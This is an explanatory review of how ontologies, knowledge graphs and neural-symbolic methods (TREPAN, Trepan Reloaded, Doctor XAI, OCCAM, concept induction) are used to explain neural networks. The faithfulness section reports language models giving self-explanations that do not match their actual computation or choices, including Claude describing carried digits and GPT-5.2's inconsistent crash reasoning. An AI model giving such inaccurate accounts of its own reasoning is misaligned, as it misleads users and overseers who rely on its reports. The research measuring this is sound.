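# Ontologies, knowledge graphs and neural-symbolic models as ways to explain AI in human concepts

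## What are ontologies and hybrid models, and why explain AI with them?

Explainable AI is the area of computer science that tries to give people reasons for what AI systems do. Much of the work concerns neural networks, which compute with unlabeled numbers, whereas people explain decisions using categories such as "crosswalk" or "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs). An ontology is a formal, shared description of the categories in a domain and the relations between them. A hybrid or neural-symbolic model combines a neural network with explicit symbols, rules or a knowledge base. Researchers use both to try to explain networks in terms their users already know.

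### Where a network looks and what it finds there

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. A photograph enters it as a grid of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies some of these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Activations from one layer are the input to the next, and the last layer produces a score for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, in small steps until the scores agree with the labels on a large set of examples. Nobody specifies what a unit should represent. Some units come to respond to fur or red patches, but nothing in the network records this.

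A common way to explain such a network's answer is with a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to it. According to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), heat maps are the most prevalent of the explanations that mark regions of an image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a network labels a photograph "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The heat map highlights the bird's head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe, but the viewer has to guess whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both counted. The same network's heat maps highlighted the head or upper body of almost every bird, whatever its species.

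In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, prints two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. Readers can't see this problem in papers that show only the map for the correct label.

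A heat map is a local explanation, which accounts for one output on one input. A global explanation describes what a model has learned to respond to in general. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) points out that local maps do not show how a network encodes things internally. Global methods can show that a unit responds to black eyes, but not whether that unit mattered for a particular image. Achtibat and colleagues combined the two approaches by tracing the score for "Northern Flicker" back through individual units and then, for each important unit, collecting other images in which it had mattered most. They found units for a "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head and for "dots" on the torso, and the dotted texture mattered most. But they chose these names themselves, from their own impression of the sample images, and another team might have written "speckled" or "breast feathers". An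 ontology provides a fixed set of names, with stated relations between them.

All the explanations so far are post hoc, meaning they explain a trained model without changing it. Another post hoc method is to train a surrogate, a simple model such as a decision tree that imitates the complex one, and read the surrogate instead. The alternative to post hoc explanation is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short list of if-then rules or a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them.

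Rudin argues that only inherently interpretable models are acceptable for high-stakes decisions. She reasons that a post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, the user cannot tell when. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, share this concern about post hoc methods but argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives some words more weight than others. Researchers had treated those weights as built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

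### A small ontology

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) repeats the usual definition of an ontology, "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". "Formal" means that a computer can draw conclusions from the ontology, and "shared" means that a community has agreed on it. The categories in an ontology are concepts, meaning that people can name them and recognise them in examples.

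Three lines are enough for a working ontology of birds:

- Woodpecker ⊑ Bird
- Flicker ⊑ Woodpecker ⊓ ∃hasMarking.Spot
- Flicker(bird17)

The notation comes from description logic, a family of logics for defining categories and inferring which ones fall under others. The sign ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "has some". The first line means that every woodpecker is a bird, and the second that every flicker is a woodpecker and has some marking that is a spot. The relation hasMarking links one individual to another. The third line means that a particular animal, bird17, is a flicker.

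A program called a reasoner can use these lines to work out facts that nobody typed in. Bird17 is a flicker, every flicker is a woodpecker and every woodpecker is a bird, so bird17 is a bird. The reasoner also concludes that bird17 has a spot, although the records list none, because description logics treat anything unstated as unknown. A database with the rule "flickers must have a spot" would report an error instead. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012) warn in *A Description Logic Primer* that people who build ontologies often go wrong by reading ontology statements of this kind as database rules.

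The sign ⊑ works in one direction only, so the reasoner cannot infer that a woodpecker with spots is a flicker. That inference would require the stronger sign ≡, "is the same as", which would be wrong here because the downy woodpecker, which is not a flicker, has white spots on its wings.

The first two lines are general axioms, which hold for every member of a category. Logicians call a collection of such axioms a TBox. The third line is a fact about an individual and belongs to the ABox. In *An Introduction to Description Logic*, Baader, Horrocks and colleagues compare the TBox to a database's schema and the ABox to its data. To explain a network's output, we can use the same general axioms for every image, but the facts about individuals have to come from a person who labels each image or from the network itself.

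Description logics differ in how much they can express, and each addition makes reasoning slower. The bird ontology needs only "and" and "has some", so it fits in a small logic called EL. Reasoning time in EL grows only polynomially with the size of the ontology, so many biomedical ontologies use EL. Adding "or", "not" and "has only" can make the time grow exponentially in the worst case. OWL, the standard ontology language of the web, is based on these logics but calls concepts "classes" and relations "properties".

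Krötzsch and colleagues stress that a name in an ontology has no meaning of its own, and only the axioms determine what can be inferred about it. If "Spot" were replaced with "X7" throughout the bird ontology, every inference would still hold. This matters for explaining AI because a reasoner can check that someone has used the word "Spot" consistently, but not that a network unit labeled "Spot" responds to spots.

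### Taxonomies, knowledge graphs and hybrid models

A taxonomy is only the hierarchy, such as flicker under woodpecker and woodpecker under bird. An ontology usually has a taxonomy at its core and adds relations such as hasMarking, along with axioms that restrict how those relations may hold. A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations, such as *Santiago – capital of – Chile*. Google popularized the term when it announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Large public examples include Wikidata, built by volunteers, and DBpedia, extracted from Wikipedia.

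Researchers disagree about the border between an ontology and a knowledge graph. Some definitions of a knowledge graph require an ontology and a reasoner, but *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) includes any graph of data meant to convey knowledge of the real world, with or without an ontology. In that paper's example, a single link in the graph can state that "Santiago is the capital of Chile", but "All capitals are cities" needs an ontology or a rule because it is about every capital. From these two statements, a reasoner can infer that Santiago is a city. According to *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023), people who work with knowledge graphs in practice rely less on such proofs and more on the graph's structure and on statistical methods, which produce links that are likely rather than certain.

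Hybrid models combine symbols of this kind with a neural network. The network may recognise the parts of a scene and pass their names to a set of rules, or training may use the rules to penalise the network for answers that break them. In *The Role of Ontologies and Knowledge in Explainable AI*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, Confalonieri, Kutz and colleagues sorted the accepted papers into two groups. Some offered ontologies that describe explainable systems and their users, in fields from chemistry to finance. Others used logic to build systems that are explainable by design. The two groups have little in common beyond the formalism, and an advance in the first does not help explain a network's inner workings.

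### What an ontology can do for an explanation

Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, distinguish three uses of ontologies. The first is as a reference model, an agreed vocabulary that lets designers, users and auditors mean the same thing by the same word. The vocabulary may cover the subject matter, such as heart disease, and may also cover explanation itself.

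Chari and colleagues built a vocabulary of that second sort, the *Explanation Ontology*. It defines fifteen types of explanation, including contrastive ones (why this treatment and not that one?) and scientific ones, which relate a result to the published literature. It links each type to attributes of the user (such as the question asked), the system (such as the method that produced the recommendation) and the interface between them. The ontology is a planning tool for system designers. For example, a designer who wants to offer clinicians scientific explanations of a patient's diabetes risk can use it to find out that the system will need a source of medical literature. Once the designer has described an explanation in the ontology's terms, a reasoner can classify it by type. The ontology does not describe what happens inside any particular model, and a false explanation would be classified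 in the same way as a true one.

The second role is common-sense reasoning. Once someone has mapped an input or a unit of a network to a concept, the explanation can use everything the ontology implies about that concept. For example, if a system's output refers to an event, an ontology of events adds that the event unfolds in time and has participants. The mapping is the hard part. Confalonieri and Guizzardi concede that it needs human supervision and manual adjustment, and that no blueprint for it exists.

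The third role is controlling how much detail an explanation gives. In a worked example, a model predicts that a patient has an 89% chance of a heart attack, and a post hoc method picks out the two inputs that contributed most (chest pain of the type "asymptomatic" and an upsloping segment in the trace of the heart's electrical activity). The system gives a doctor this explanation unchanged. For a lay reader, it moves up the ontology to a more general concept. In the example's ontology, "asymptomatic" and "upsloping" together define "high blood pressure", and a high probability maps to the phrase "high risk". The system therefore tells the lay reader that the risk is high because of high blood pressure.

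The article presents an argument with illustrations and lists testing such explanations on people as an open problem. It adds that an ontology may itself need explaining.

### Understandable, faithful, and right by the experts

The lay version of the heart explanation is easy to read, but the model never computed anything called high blood pressure. The ontology added that term afterwards. Doctors also don't diagnose high blood pressure this way, because they measure it with a cuff. The definition is simplified for illustration, but it shows three requirements that are easy to confuse. An explanation should be understandable to its reader, report what determined the model's output (faithfulness), and fit the way experts in the field reason.

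The literature often uses only two words, "faithfulness" and "plausibility", for these three things. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), it means agreement with what the user already knows about the task. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, measures it against an expert's answer. For example, a plausible heat map for pneumonia marks the areas of the lung where a radiologist would look. A patient may be convinced by an explanation that a radiologist would reject, so it is useful to distinguish convincing people from matching an expert's answer.

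An explanation can meet any one of these demands without meeting the others. A printout of every weight and multiplication in a network is perfectly faithful, but it is unreadable and looks nothing like a diagnosis. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice of an explanation that is only understandable. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history, not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black". Anyone can follow that sentence, but it misstates the computation and no criminologist would accept it as a reason. An explanation could also fit only expert reasoning. A text generator trained on radiologists' reports could write a paragraph to accompany each output of a separate image network. The paragraph may reason just as a radiologist would,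 but the patient could not follow its language, and nothing would tie it to what the image network did.

Two demands can also hold without the third. Rudin describes a model of three rules that predicts re-arrest from age and the number of past crimes. The model is readable and is its own explanation, but it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which a judge would also want to weigh. By contrast, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths through its network to add 36 and 59. One estimated the approximate sum while the other worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described carrying the 1, as schools teach it. That explanation is clear and a teacher would approve of it, but it does not describe how the model got the answer.

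Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to test. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that asking people does not help, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also recommend assessing how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, rather than labeling it faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation simplifies and so will always have a counterexample.

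Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put a number on it. One language model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer to a slightly different question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

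If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ran from 11% to 37%, so the explanations did carry information. But between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, misled all five predictor models. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

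*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from the same year, argues, however, that a language model's explanations of itself are unlikely to come from real introspection, and that the usual tests, which alter the input and observe the output, do not suit them. Another difficulty is that prediction tests an explanation only against the model's behaviour, and testing it against the mechanism requires looking inside the model. In Rudin's example, the rule about race would help an observer predict the re-arrest model quite well but would still be false about what the model computes. Similarly, an observer who wrongly believed that Claude carries the 1 would have predicted its answer to 36 + 59 correctly.

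## How can an ontology reshape an explanation built from a model's inputs and outputs?

Many companies sell access to a model without releasing its weights, so looking inside it is not always possible. Closed-box methods only require running the model. They feed it many inputs, record the outputs and fit a readable model to the input-output pairs. An ontology can guide the choice of inputs or restrict the vocabulary of the resulting explanation.

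### TREPAN: a tree that imitates a network

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is the income above €50,000?", and each path through it ends in an answer. TREPAN chooses tests that separate the training examples by the network's outputs, right or wrong, whereas most tree-growing algorithms use the correct labels.

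TREPAN also makes up examples so that it doesn't run short of data as the tree grows. In an ordinary decision tree, every test divides the examples again, so the lowest tests may rest on a handful of cases. If a branch covers women over 60, TREPAN draws random values for their other features, runs the network on these invented women and adds the results to its data. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases for each test.

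To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN gives each one a score:

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree and the network agree. A branch with 40% of the cases and 80% agreement scores 0.08, so it comes before a branch with 10% of the cases and 50% agreement, which scores 0.05. A branch stops growing when the network gives almost all its cases the same answer. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests. Some of these tests have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which keeps the tree small but makes each test harder to read.

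On examples that neither the network nor the tree had seen, fidelity was 95.9% for Congressional voting records, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and 85.7% for recognising promoters, where gene copying begins. The heart disease tree gave the correct diagnosis 81.8% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree grown directly from the patient data.

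A fidelity of 85.7% means that the tree and the network disagree on one case in seven. Fidelity also needs to be compared with a baseline, because if a network refuses 85% of loan applications, a tree that refuses all of them has a fidelity of 85%.

Craven and Shavlik's networks had at most one hidden layer. Li, Song and colleagues (2022) surveyed ways of combining trees and networks and concluded that ordinary trees are too limited to do the same for later deep networks. A tree also needs inputs that mean something on their own, because a test such as "is pixel 5,012 brighter than 0.3?" would not help anyone understand a decision.

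### Trepan Reloaded: favouring general concepts

In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (2021), Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues changed how TREPAN chooses its tests. Their algorithm, Trepan Reloaded, requires someone to link a dataset's columns to concepts in an ontology. It then favours columns linked to more general concepts, on the hypothesis that people find these concepts easier to understand.

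The algorithm measures how specific a concept X is by its information content:

IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts under X) ÷ log(number of concepts in the ontology)

The concepts under X include X itself and the empty concept ⊥, which has no members and so falls under everything. The article shows part of an ontology for bank loans, with 13 concepts. Gender has four concepts under it (Gender, Male, Female and ⊥), so its information content is 1 − log 4 ÷ log 13, or 0.46. LoanApplicant has only itself and ⊥ under it, which gives 0.73. Concepts near the top of the hierarchy score close to 0.

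A tree-growing algorithm usually rates a test by its information gain, the amount by which the test reduces uncertainty about the answer. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of cases with each answer. It is 1 when two answers are equally common and 0 when all cases have the same answer. The information gain, IG, is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy of the groups after it, weighted by their size. Trepan Reloaded reduces this gain for specific concepts:

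IG′(X) = (1 − IC(X)) × IG(X)

It sets IG′ to 0 if X is missing from the ontology or has the maximum information content of 1.

The article gives no information gains for its loan data, so this example uses invented applicants. Suppose a network approves 100 of 200 applicants, and marital status has the same information content as LoanApplicant.

| Test | Approved by the network | IG | 1 − IC | IG′ |
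|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 70 of 100 men, 30 of 100 women | 0.119 | 0.54 | 0.064 |
| Marital status | 75 of 100 married, 25 of 100 unmarried | 0.189 | 0.27 | 0.051 |

Trepan Reloaded starts the tree with gender, whereas information gain alone would select marital status. With only the gender test, the tree would agree with the network on 140 applicants, compared with 150 for marital status. In this ontology, a concept with only ⊥ beneath it needs more than twice Gender's information gain to be chosen over it.

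The result also depends on how much detail the ontology's builder included. If the builder added "Married" and "Single" under marital status, it would have four concepts under it, as Gender does. The two penalties would then be equal and marital status would be chosen, even though the network had not changed. Confalonieri and colleagues acknowledge that the same domain can be formalised at different levels of detail.

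A column that is missing from the ontology cannot appear in the tree. In the article's loan example, the ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the tree could use neither. Gender was more general than the concepts for being married or self-employed, and the algorithm used it first. A rejected applicant who read this tree would not learn whether credit history affected the decision, even if the network relied on it heavily.

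This does not show up in the fidelity figures. Confalonieri and colleagues found that fidelity, averaged over small, medium and large trees, was 92.7% for the original TREPAN and 92.6% for Trepan Reloaded on the loan data, and 89.2% and 88.2% on heart disease. Trees that use different columns can agree with a network almost equally often, for instance when the columns contain overlapping information, so a tree can predict well and still use the wrong features, as Rudin's rule about race does.

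Using the ontology reduced fidelity only slightly, and in a user study people answered questions about the ontology trees faster and more accurately. In *TREPAN Reloaded*, an earlier version of the work, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019) argued that losing some fidelity is well worth it for a more understandable explanation, because the only way to keep all of it is to keep the unreadable network. Under Rudin's argument against post hoc explanations, that loss is unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

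The preference for general concepts has weaker support. The 2019 version cites a 1976 study by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues, but that study found an advantage for concepts in the middle of a hierarchy. For example, people recognise a chair faster as a chair than as furniture or as a kitchen chair. The formula for information content, however, always favours the more general concept.

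### Doctor XAI: choosing which patients to test

TREPAN's invented examples can be unrealistic, because it draws each feature separately and may combine values that never occur together. The problem is worse with medical records, where there are thousands of possible diagnoses, spread over several visits. *Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) used an ontology to produce more realistic examples. It explained single predictions by Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from those at past visits.

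Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases, and the ninth edition (ICD-9) arranges these codes in a hierarchy. Doctor XAI first uses the hierarchy to find real patients who resemble the one whose prediction needs explaining. If we only check whether codes match, a broken hand is as different from a broken wrist as from food poisoning. Doctor XAI instead scores the similarity of two codes as

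2d ÷ (a + b + 2d)

where d is the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy down to the closest category that contains both codes, and a and b are the steps from that category down to each code. Two codes directly under a category three steps from the top score 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. Codes that share only the top of the hierarchy score 0. The method combines these scores into a distance between visits and then into a distance between whole patient histories, which may differ in length.

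The method then creates artificial patients by deleting related diagnoses together from the histories of these real neighbours. In one example, a patient has seven different codes over four visits. Three begin with 276 (disorders of fluid and acid-base balance), three with 530 (diseases of the oesophagus), and the last is 507 (inflammation of the lungs from inhaled material). If the method happens to pick 276.4, it also deletes 276.1 and 276.2 from every visit. Deleting codes by group allows 2³, or 8, versions of this patient. Deleting them one by one would allow 2⁷, or 128, most of which would leave part of a condition in place.

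Doctor XAI then runs Doctor AI on the artificial patients, turns each patient's history into a row of numbers and fits a small decision tree to the predictions. A code counts 0.5 if it appears in the last visit, 0.25 if it appears in the one before and so on, and the method adds up these values. The explanation is the path that the original patient follows through the tree. In one published rule, a condition on code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure, means that the diagnosis must have occurred at least once in the last three visits.

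Panigutti and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 intensive-care patients. They compared it with two versions that changed each code's number at random and independently of the others. One still used the hierarchy to find neighbours, while the other looked only for matching codes. The table gives mean fidelity for different numbers of real neighbours. Fidelity is measured as an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false diagnoses, so it is not comparable with TREPAN's percentages.

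| How the method finds neighbours | How it changes them | 10 neighbours | 30 neighbours | 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9 hierarchy | Deletes related codes | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| ICD-9 hierarchy | Random changes | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Matching codes | Random changes | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

With 10 neighbours, the ontology raised fidelity from 0.77 to 0.89. The gain came from deleting related codes together, since using the hierarchy only to find neighbours gave 0.73, slightly worse than not using it. With 50 neighbours, the gain almost disappeared. Panigutti and colleagues tested each version on artificial patients from its own neighbourhood. Deleting whole groups produces fewer distinct patients, so part of the gap may come from an easier test.

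They also report how well the tree matches Doctor AI on the original patient, measured as the share of 272 diagnosis groups on which the two agree. Almost every score is above 0.9. Such scores are easy to reach, because Doctor AI predicts only ten of these groups for each patient, and a tree that predicted no diagnoses would still score 0.96.

A closed-box method can explain a poor model as easily as a good one, so high fidelity does not mean that the model deserves attention. On these patients, Doctor AI's top ten predictions included 35% of the diagnoses that followed, while repeating each patient's most frequent earlier diagnoses captured 38%. Panigutti and colleagues note that good predictions were not their aim. A closed-box method also needs no cooperation from the model's maker, which makes it useful to outside auditors. Panigutti later studied its use for auditing a fictional commercial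 system that supports clinical decisions.

Doctor XAI applies the ontology to the inputs, so its rules can still name specific diagnoses. But because it groups codes 276.1, 276.2 and 276.4 and always deletes them together, the deletions cannot show which of them affected the prediction. Only differences between the real neighbours can show that, and a rule may name 276.4 when the prediction depended on 276.2.

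### OCCAM: removing concepts from photographs

Hospital records arrive with codes attached, but photographs do not. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, used other AI models to supply the missing names. Their method explains an image classifier in four steps:

1. A language model that accepts images, Gemma 3, lists concepts it finds in the photograph, such as "beak" or "feathers".
2. A segmentation model, SAM 3, marks the pixels that belong to each concept. OCCAM discards any concept that it cannot locate.
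3. An image-editing model removes one concept at a time and fills the gap with plausible background.
4. The classifier processes each edited image, and OCCAM records how far its confidence in the original answer falls.

If confidence in "macaw" drops from 90% to 30% when the feathers are removed, the feathers score 0.6. OCCAM stores every such result in a knowledge graph that links images, concepts, predicted classes and scores. Users can then query the graph to find, for example, the average drop from removing each concept across all images classified as macaws. A language model turns the results into a written report.

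Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that needs access to a network's internals. Removing a concept found by OCCAM reduced the confidence of ResNet50, a common image classifier, by 47% on average, compared with 44% for one found by CE-FAM. OCCAM also found usable concepts in 99.6% of images, while CE-FAM did so in 82.0%. Which method was better at marking the right region depended on the classifier. OCCAM succeeded in 68% of cases and CE-FAM in 53% on one classifier, but on another OCCAM succeeded in 66% and CE-FAM in 78%.

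A large drop in confidence can have a trivial cause. In the published macaw example, the classifier relies most on "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage", according to the report, and much less on the beak or the eye. Four of those five names describe the whole bird. Removing the whole bird also removes its beak, eyes and feathers, so the drop in confidence is weak evidence of which of them the classifier used.

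In a later experiment, Russo and colleagues adjusted the scores for the size of the removed region, then selected the three most influential concepts for each of several models that match images with text. Removing one of the three concepts reduced the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 76% to 26%, and removing all three reduced it to 8%. The main paper does not report the effect of removing random regions of the same size, which would show how much of the fall is due to the concepts themselves.

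The same experiment found surprising associations. Hair mattered to all the models for the class "volleyball", and "youth" was among the most influential concepts for a model called SigLIP. Such findings could reveal a bias in the training photographs. But because an editing program cannot remove youth itself from a picture, it removes the pixels that the segmentation model returned for the word, and these may cover an entire player.

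### An ontology imposed or induced

Trepan Reloaded and Doctor XAI use an ontology that people wrote before anyone ran the model. Russo and colleagues call OCCAM's ontology induced because it comes from measurements of the classifier's behaviour. An induced ontology can include things that no expert would have thought to list, such as hair in volleyball pictures. If OCCAM were applied to loans, nobody would have to list credit history in advance.

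However, the measurements determine only the scores. The names come from Gemma 3, and a concept gets a score only if Gemma 3 outputs its name and SAM 3 can outline it. The names also lack the agreed meanings that make an ontology "shared". The measurements do not establish that every parrot is avian, or that "feathers" and "plumage" are the same thing. OCCAM's graph has a formal schema, and Russo and colleagues ran a reasoner to check, for instance, that every experiment was linked to an image and a concept. But their analyses mainly use stored results rather than inferences, so the graph works more like a well-organised record of experiments than like the bird ontology.

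The graph's structure may still help people use the results. Russo and colleagues had a language model write reports on five classes from the same measurements in three forms: plain text, a simple structured file and a graph it could query. Thirty non-experts rated the reports from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.55 for plain text, 4.33 for the file and 4.70 for the graph. Four language models also rated the graph reports highest, but five classes are too few to establish a difference this small.

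An imposed ontology has clearer meanings, but someone has to connect it to the data. For Trepan Reloaded, Confalonieri and colleagues wrote an ontology of 29 classes and 66 axioms for heart disease and another of 28 classes and 65 axioms for loans. The heart ontology had more than twice as many classes as there are features in Craven and Shavlik's version of the dataset, which has 13. Confalonieri and Guizzardi warn that writing a new ontology for every dataset can be impractical when time is short or the application is large. They suggest linking columns to a general resource such as DBpedia instead, but people would still have to check and correct the links.

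Doctor XAI avoided most of this work because hospitals had already coded every diagnosis for billing. ConceptTree, another variant of TREPAN that Confalonieri and colleagues describe, can save work by forming its concepts from correlated columns, although experts can also define them. Finding correlations takes very little computation, but it doesn't provide a name for each group or a reason why its members belong together.

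Even when data is linked to the right concept, an explanation can be as ambiguous as the heat map of the woodpecker's red stripe. OCCAM removes a beak's colour, shape and texture together, so a classifier that recognises beaks could lose as much confidence as one that responds to any patch of glossy black.

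## How are concepts from an ontology attached to a network's internal units?

Researchers with access to a model's weights can record how strongly each internal unit activates on each image and look for a concept that fits the pattern. Finding a concept that fits has proved much easier than showing that the network uses it.

### Earlier ways of naming what a network detects

David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection in 2017 for convolutional networks, where each unit scans the whole image and produces a grid of activations, one for each position. Network Dissection keeps the positions with the strongest activations and compares them with outlines that people have drawn around every object, part and material. The score for a concept is the area that these positions share with the concept's outlines, divided by the total area the two cover. If they cover 200 pixels in total and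 share 50, the score is 0.25. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest score. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) points out that drawing such outlines takes a lot of work, which limits where the method can be used.

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, represent a concept as a direction in the activations of a whole layer, so the concept need not belong to a single unit. To study stripes, a researcher collects images with and without them, records the layer's activations on both sets and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier defines the direction for "more striped", and the researcher then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". Unlike Network Dissection, which only labels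 units, this tests whether the network's output is sensitive to the concept, but the researcher has to choose the concept in advance.

In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended Network Dissection from single names to logical formulas, such as "water or river, but not blue". Some of these compositional explanations described a coherent category, while others combined unrelated concepts. In 2021, Manuel de Sousa Ribeiro and João Leite connected activations to an ontology by training small "mapping networks", each of which uses the main network's activations to predict whether one concept from the ontology applies to the input. If the ontology defines a kitchen as a room with a stove, and the mapping networks detect a room and a stove, a reasoner can derive "kitchen" and list the steps as a justification. The logic is valid, but the main network may have arrived at "kitchen" in some other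 way.

Most such methods need a fairly small set of concepts that someone chose in advance. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) call the assumption that such concepts suit a neural network "an as-yet unfounded conjecture". They instead search a very large hierarchy of concepts automatically.

### Concept induction, followed through one neuron

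Concept induction finds a logical description that covers a set of positive examples and excludes a set of negative ones. It has three inputs: the positive examples, the negative examples and an ontology that contains facts about both. A perfect description often doesn't exist, so the program ranks the candidates by coverage:

coverage = (positives the description covers + negatives it leaves out) ÷ (all positives and negatives)

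Dalal and colleagues applied this to ResNet50V2, a convolutional network that they had trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as "street", "kitchen" and "bathroom". The network classified 86.5% of validation images correctly. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have listed the objects in each picture, but the network never received these lists. The team examined the 64 units, or neurons, in the last layer before the output, because late layers tend to respond to objects and early ones to lines and textures.

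Their ontology was only a taxonomy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. A photograph connects to it only through listed objects whose names exactly match class names, so a picture with a "door" connects to the class "door". A class can cover a photograph only if one of the listed objects falls under it, which leaves far fewer than 2 million real candidates. About a third of the resulting labels name a single kind of object, such as "night table", and the rest join two, as in "footboard ⊓ chain". The team uses that label for pictures that show both objects, although strictly it describes one thing that is both a footboard and a chain.

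In an earlier version of the work, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) give the full calculation for neuron 1. Its highest activation across 1,370 photographs was 10.90. Photographs that reached at least 80% of this value (8.72) were positive examples, those at or below 20% (2.18) were negative examples, and the rest were not used. The induction program, ECII, returned "cross_walk" with a coverage of 0.994.

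That number is less impressive than it looks because negative examples outnumber positive ones, and a description gets credit for every negative it leaves out. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a description that covered no photographs would score 0.99. All the labels in the 2024 results had a coverage above 0.96. The label for neuron 60, "paper towels, jar", scored 0.999, but when the team tried 87 new pictures of paper towels and jars, none activated the neuron.

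The test on new pictures therefore matters much more than the coverage. For neuron 1, the team searched Google Images for "cross_walk", collected 233 pictures and ran 186 of them through the network. The neuron activated for 165 of the 186 (88.7%). It also activated for 28.9% of the pictures found with the other neurons' labels. The team confirms a label if at least 80% of its own pictures activate the neuron, so "cross_walk" passed.

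The remaining 47 crosswalk pictures, used for a statistical test, produced an average activation of 4.17, compared with 0.67 for pictures of other things. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001), according to a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the activations and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

### How many neurons received a label

Fourteen of the 64 neurons did not activate on any photograph. Among the other 50, concept induction produced confirmed labels for 20, and 19 of these also passed the statistical test. The exception was neuron 0, labeled "building", which activated almost as often on other pictures as on pictures of buildings.

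Dalal and colleagues ran the same tests on labels from two other sources, CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to match neurons with the 20,000 most common English words. They gave GPT-4 the lists of objects in the positive and negative photographs and asked it to name what distinguished the positive ones.

| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Neurons that also passed the statistical test | Distinct validated labels, as reported |
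|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The team concluded that concept induction did best, judging by the number of distinct labels. Their detailed tables give slightly different totals. If each label that passes for at least one neuron is counted once, concept induction has 18, GPT-4 has 14 and CLIP-Dissect has 5. GPT-4 comes first if neurons are counted instead of labels.

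GPT-4's labels were often the names of scenes that the network was trained to recognise, such as "Kitchen" and "Bedroom", which is unsurprising for neurons next to the output. "Open fireplace, coffee table" is more informative than "Living Room" if it is true, but more specific labels are not necessarily more accurate. GPT-4 labeled neuron 1 "Street Scene", and 92.1% of street scenes activated it, compared with 29.9% of other pictures. The figures for "cross_walk" are almost the same, so we can't tell from this test which label is better. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people also found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand.

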